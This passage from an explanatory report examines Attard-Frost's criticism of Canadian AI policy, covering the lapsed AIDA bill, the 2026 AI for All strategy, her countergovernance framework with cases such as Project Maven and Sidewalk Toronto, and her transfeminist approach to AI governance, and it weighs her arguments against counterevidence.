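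Value-chain research could be useful to both sides. The most powerful systems need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to track than software. A regulator who followed the hardware, as she and Widder recommend, would learn about mining, energy use and who could train such a system.

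## What does she criticise in Canadian AI policy, and what does she propose instead?

Attard-Frost's main complaint about Canadian AI policy is that officials and companies develop it among themselves and involve everyone else late or not at all. She made this criticism of AIDA, the federal bill that lapsed in January 2025, and of the consultation for AI for All, the national strategy of June 2026. She also criticises AI for All for relying on voluntary measures. She wants the government to involve the public before it drafts a law, and she has set out steps that workers and communities can take to oppose harmful AI systems.

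### What AIDA would have required

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, introduced AIDA in June 2022 alongside two privacy acts. His ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had drafted the bill. The host of an event held by the law firm Gowling WLG (2025) described Mark Schaan, who had led the ministry's AI work, as "intimately involved" in developing it.

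The bill targeted "high-impact" AI systems. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) explains that companies that developed, provided or operated these systems would have had to assess and reduce risks, keep records and disclose key information. Companies that broke the rules would have faced fines and criminal charges. *Regulating AI in Canada* (Scassa, 2023) states that the bill also set rules for using anonymised data in AI.

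But the original text left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations, so a company selling hiring software could not tell from the bill whether it was covered. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reported that critics worried about how much of the substance was still to come. An AI and Data Commissioner would enforce the law, but the commissioner would be an official in the same ministry that promotes the AI industry.

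### Her objections to the bill

Attard-Frost told Hendrix in February 2024 that the ministry had drafted AIDA without real public consultation. In early 2023, about seven months after Champagne tabled AIDA, a working group at the same ministry published advice on involving the public in AI policy. The group had commissioned a study of about 1,200 Canadians, which she said clearly showed that people wanted to help design AI regulation.

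The contrast is embarrassing for the ministry, though the drafters may not have had those results in 2022. The government had them by November 2023, when it proposed amendments to make the bill more specific. The Canadian Union of Public Employees then had to ask the Commons industry committee for enough time to study the changes.

She also objected to the bill's omissions, saying in The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work* that it "fails to engage" with many concerns about AI displacing workers or devaluing their labour. Regulations could not easily fix this later, because the bill defined harm as something that happens to an individual, such as an injury or a financial loss. A gradual fall in translators' pay across the country would hardly fit that definition. She returned to the subject in her 2025 paper on AI and jobs with Hung, Li and Katrak.

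Canadian AI policy also had a gap on creative work. A witness cited Attard-Frost's brief on generative AI in testimony to a House of Commons committee on the theft of creators' intellectual property. The same witness wanted someone outside ISED to redraft AIDA.

The industry committee had heard 137 witnesses and received 113 briefs by the time the bill died. In her January 2025 op-ed, Attard-Frost used these submissions to argue that the bill did not protect the people who most needed protection. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the government to rethink it around human, labour and privacy rights. The Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations during drafting. Attard-Frost also wrote that government records showed the bill had been developed mostly in private, with a select group of industry representatives.

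That is strong evidence of how widely people disliked the bill, but the op-ed quotes only its critics. The Logic also reported dissatisfaction among businesses, which found the proposed rules too vague and thought they would stifle innovation.

### The case for passing it anyway

Some supporters of AIDA accepted that it was flawed but still wanted Parliament to pass it quickly. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, joined dozens of researchers and executives in an open letter urging this in April 2023. On 5 February 2024, he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Canada needed a law at once, even an imperfect one, because AI was advancing so fast (*Evidence Number 108*, 2024).

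There was also a practical argument for passing the bill quickly. The government expected to need about two years after passage to write the regulations, so every month in committee also delayed the day when any company had to comply. The government could have consulted the public on the missing details during those two years. Attard-Frost's objections about the regulator's independence and the definition of harm are harder to answer with later consultation, since Parliament would have had to settle both in the act itself.

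In her op-ed, Attard-Frost blames the bill's failure on unclear requirements, limited public participation and a collapsing government that would not take responsibility for its errors. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, by her former co-author Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber, similarly argues that the bill's shortcomings delayed it until it died. The immediate cause was the prorogation of Parliament, which also ended the two privacy acts in Bill C-27. But the committee had been responsible for the bill since April 2023, and criticism of the bill probably explains much of the delay. Its failure was not inevitable, and in February 2024 Attard-Frost herself thought it could well get through the Commons that year.

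She expected the next government to be Conservative and to take a lighter approach to AI regulation, but the Liberals won the 2025 election under Mark Carney and took a lighter approach themselves.

### AI for All

Evan Solomon, Carney's AI minister, opened a 30-day consultation on a new strategy in October 2025. Attard-Frost called it an "untrustworthy mystery box" in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an op-ed that the technology news site BetaKit published on 9 February 2026. She wrote that critics had faulted the emphasis on business and the neglect of human rights and labour. The short deadline and specialised questions also made it hard for ordinary people to take part. More than 150 people and organisations had signed an open letter asking Solomon for more time, a more equitable task force and a rewritten survey.

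The government called it the largest public consultation in the ministry's history. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy draws mixed reviews from across tech ecosystem* reported 64,600 responses from over 11,300 participants. On average, participants answered fewer than six of the survey's 26 questions. They may have picked the questions they cared about, or many may have found the rest too technical.

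The government then used AI models from four companies to read the answers and identify common themes, according to Geist (2026) in *An Illusion of Consensus*. This saves time, but participants cannot tell whether an unusual point was included in the summary.

Renjie Butalid, co-founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, made a related complaint in the institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025): civil society groups are expected to volunteer their expertise in 30-day consultations, while companies can send paid policy staff. Attard-Frost wrote an essay for the same volume, "Algorithmic justice vs. state power".

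When the strategy came out in June 2026, The Walrus quoted Attard-Frost and several other experts in *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026). The government calls trust the strategy's "North Star", but she thought the protections were too weak to earn it. The government planned to revive its privacy and online safety bills, but did not commit to a law for any type of high-risk AI system. Instead, it proposed voluntary certification, standards and talks with AI companies. As she read it, the strategy would not require companies to take part or the government to publish the findings of its safety investigations.

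Others read the strategy similarly. Lawyers interviewed in Mach's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* expected AI safeguards to come through several laws, with privacy standards closer to those of the European Union and California. Geist (2026) criticised the lack of a requirement for companies to disclose which works they had used to train their models. But Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, welcomed the strategy as the first federal one on AI to look beyond research and innovation and involve the whole of government.

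Attard-Frost now gave AIDA some credit, saying that despite its flaws it had contained "some clear requirements" for companies and mandates for public disclosure. Her emphasis had changed since her January 2025 op-ed, in which she called the bill ineffective and reported that critics found its requirements vague. She did not say that Parliament should have passed it. But if AIDA was better in these respects than what followed, the people who wanted an imperfect law quickly had a stronger case than she allowed in her op-ed.

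### Would regulation make people trust AI?

Attard-Frost supported her criticism with opinion polls. In one from 2026, 67% of Canadians said AI made them nervous and 26% said it excited them. In another from 2025, 34% were willing to trust AI and 75% expected the government to regulate it. The polls are good evidence that regulation would be popular, but not that it would make people trust AI. Some of the nervous respondents may be worried about losing their jobs, which safety rules would do little to prevent.

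She compared AI with aviation, food and nuclear energy, where clear and consistently enforced rules help people trust the product. On Signal49 Research's podcast *Building Canada’s AI Advantage*, recorded after the strategy came out, she also asked for a shift away from a "technocratic, expert-driven mentality". She wanted Indigenous communities, precarious workers and founders of small companies, among others, to lead the national conversation on AI. The comparison is reasonable but in some tension with this advice, since passengers trust aircraft largely because specialist agencies inspect them.

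The two ideas can be combined if the public helps decide which harms matter and specialists then check for them. She suggested that the government run a campaign to build civic AI literacy, hold a national series of town halls, or publish a white paper inviting comment on a proposed law, all of which would suit the first task. In the same Walrus article, Vass Bednar, who runs a Canadian policy institute, doubted that AI education would change people's minds if the products themselves were unreliable.

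On the podcast, Attard-Frost welcomed $15 million for Statistics Canada to track the social, economic and labour effects of AI, though she took it as a tacit admission that governments had been making decisions without good evidence. She also asked for more money for the social sciences and humanities. As a social scientist she has a stake in that funding, but her review of 84 initiatives had found that the evidence was missing.

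She was less convincing on why AI talent leaves Canada. She blamed culture and doubted that innovation policy would ever fix the problem. Jaxson Khan, a former government adviser who appeared on the same podcast, also blamed culture, but he meant that Canadian investors and buyers avoid risk. His explanation suggests different remedies, such as buying more from Canadian firms, and Attard-Frost offered no evidence that favoured her explanation over his.

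Canada's dependence on American technology affects how she handles her own research data. Many universities run on Microsoft, Google or Amazon cloud services, so she keeps her interview recordings and transcripts on an encrypted local drive. Some universities are trying to require researchers to put such data in the cloud. She would like a national discussion of these ordinary IT systems, which get less attention than the AI built on them.

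### Countergovernance

In her January 2025 op-ed, Attard-Frost told Canadians not to wait for the next government. She said they could write AI rules with their co-workers and communities, as the Elementary Teachers' Federation of Ontario and the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Manitoba had already done for their members. The Manitoba college is not a typical example of bottom-up regulation, because it has legal authority over the province's doctors.

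She had developed the idea more fully in "AI Countergovernance", a December 2023 essay. Scholars first used "countergovernance" for one state's response to another's decisions, and later for citizens' opposition to their own government, and Attard-Frost applies it to AI. In participatory design, another way to involve the public, affected people help shape the technology, whereas in countergovernance they try to change how the organisation behind it makes decisions.

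She told Hendrix that there are four main activities. A call centre whose managers want software that monitors workers' emotions can illustrate them.

1. **Talk.** The workers discuss what they value, what they fear and whether the software could help them.
2. **Investigate.** They find out which privacy and labour laws apply, how well anyone enforces them and what happened at other workplaces.
3. **Build awareness.** They share what they have learned through explainers, reading lists or podcasts.
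4. **Oppose.** They act together against the software, or against the managers' plan for using it.

Attard-Frost doesn't think the workers need to know exactly how the software works. She thinks the employer's reasons for wanting it matter more. The workers would need much more technical knowledge to build their own system, and she would want them to go through the first three activities before deciding to build one.

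One of her main cases is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and some resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. Attard-Frost overstated the result when she said the employees had got Google to exclude military partnerships from its plans. In the AI principles it published that June, Google ruled out weapons but said it would continue other work with the military. The employees won a real concession but had no means of making it last. Google later took on military partnerships, as she acknowledges, and in 2025 it also dropped the pledge on weapons.

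Sidewalk Toronto was a plan by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, for a high-technology district on Toronto's waterfront. Residents objected to the possible loss of privacy and to a private company profiting from public land. They held town halls and drew up alternative plans. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Attard-Frost grants this, but notes that many observers thought local opposition was a significant factor.

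Sidewalk Labs' withdrawal doesn't show whether opponents influenced the project, because the pandemic was reason enough to abandon a large property development. Changes made in October 2019, before the pandemic, are better evidence. The public agency in charge of the waterfront got Sidewalk Labs to limit its plan to 12 acres and give up its proposed trust for managing urban data. Both changes addressed opponents' complaints, so the opponents probably had some influence.

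The 2023 Hollywood strikes show how a victory can last longer when it is written into a contract that a union can enforce. The writers' contract says that studios cannot make a writer use AI. Attard-Frost wrote in the op-ed that the unions had also regulated the training of AI on their members' work. This overstates what the writers won, because their union only reserved the right to argue that such training was prohibited.

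In each of these cases, the opponents had some power before they began. Google needed its engineers, the studios needed writers, and Sidewalk Labs needed a public agency's approval. People who depend on an agency's automated decisions may have nothing similar to withhold. Talking, investigating and building awareness could help them find allies, but the four activities don't by themselves give them a way to make an agency listen. The opponents in these cases also got at least part of what they wanted, so the cases provide little evidence about how often countergovernance fails.

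### Transfeminist AI governance

Attard-Frost's other proposal starts with the people the rules overlook. She published "Transfeminist AI governance" in the journal *First Monday* in April 2025, according to the bibliographic database dblp. As in her dissertation, she draws on trans and feminist ethics and puts power, participation and injustice at the centre of AI governance. Trans people are her main example of a group that AI can harm and policymakers tend to forget.

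She had described some of these harms to Hendrix a year earlier. An AI system that sorts faces into male and female has no correct answer for a person who is neither. Researchers call this a representational harm, and it can begin with the labels in the training data. AI could also affect trans people's work and income more than other people's. Attard-Frost said she never heard policymakers discuss binary gender classifiers, and that the economic effects needed much more study.

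In the article, she used critical self-reflexivity, a method in which a researcher re-examines her own work from a new position. She wrote three reflections reinterpreting the findings of three of her empirical studies of AI governance, in Canada and globally. She concluded that the structure of large governance systems puts industry's needs ahead of those of marginalised communities, a conclusion similar to the one in her Alberta job talk.

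This is a useful way to find questions that the original studies missed. A researcher who has counted government programmes for industry can then ask which communities had none. But the article is not an independent test of her earlier findings, because she is reinterpreting the same evidence, and any bias in how she collected it remains. Showing that the structure of these systems causes the exclusion would require new evidence, such as a comparison of whether policies that trans people helped to write prevented more harm than similar policies written without them.
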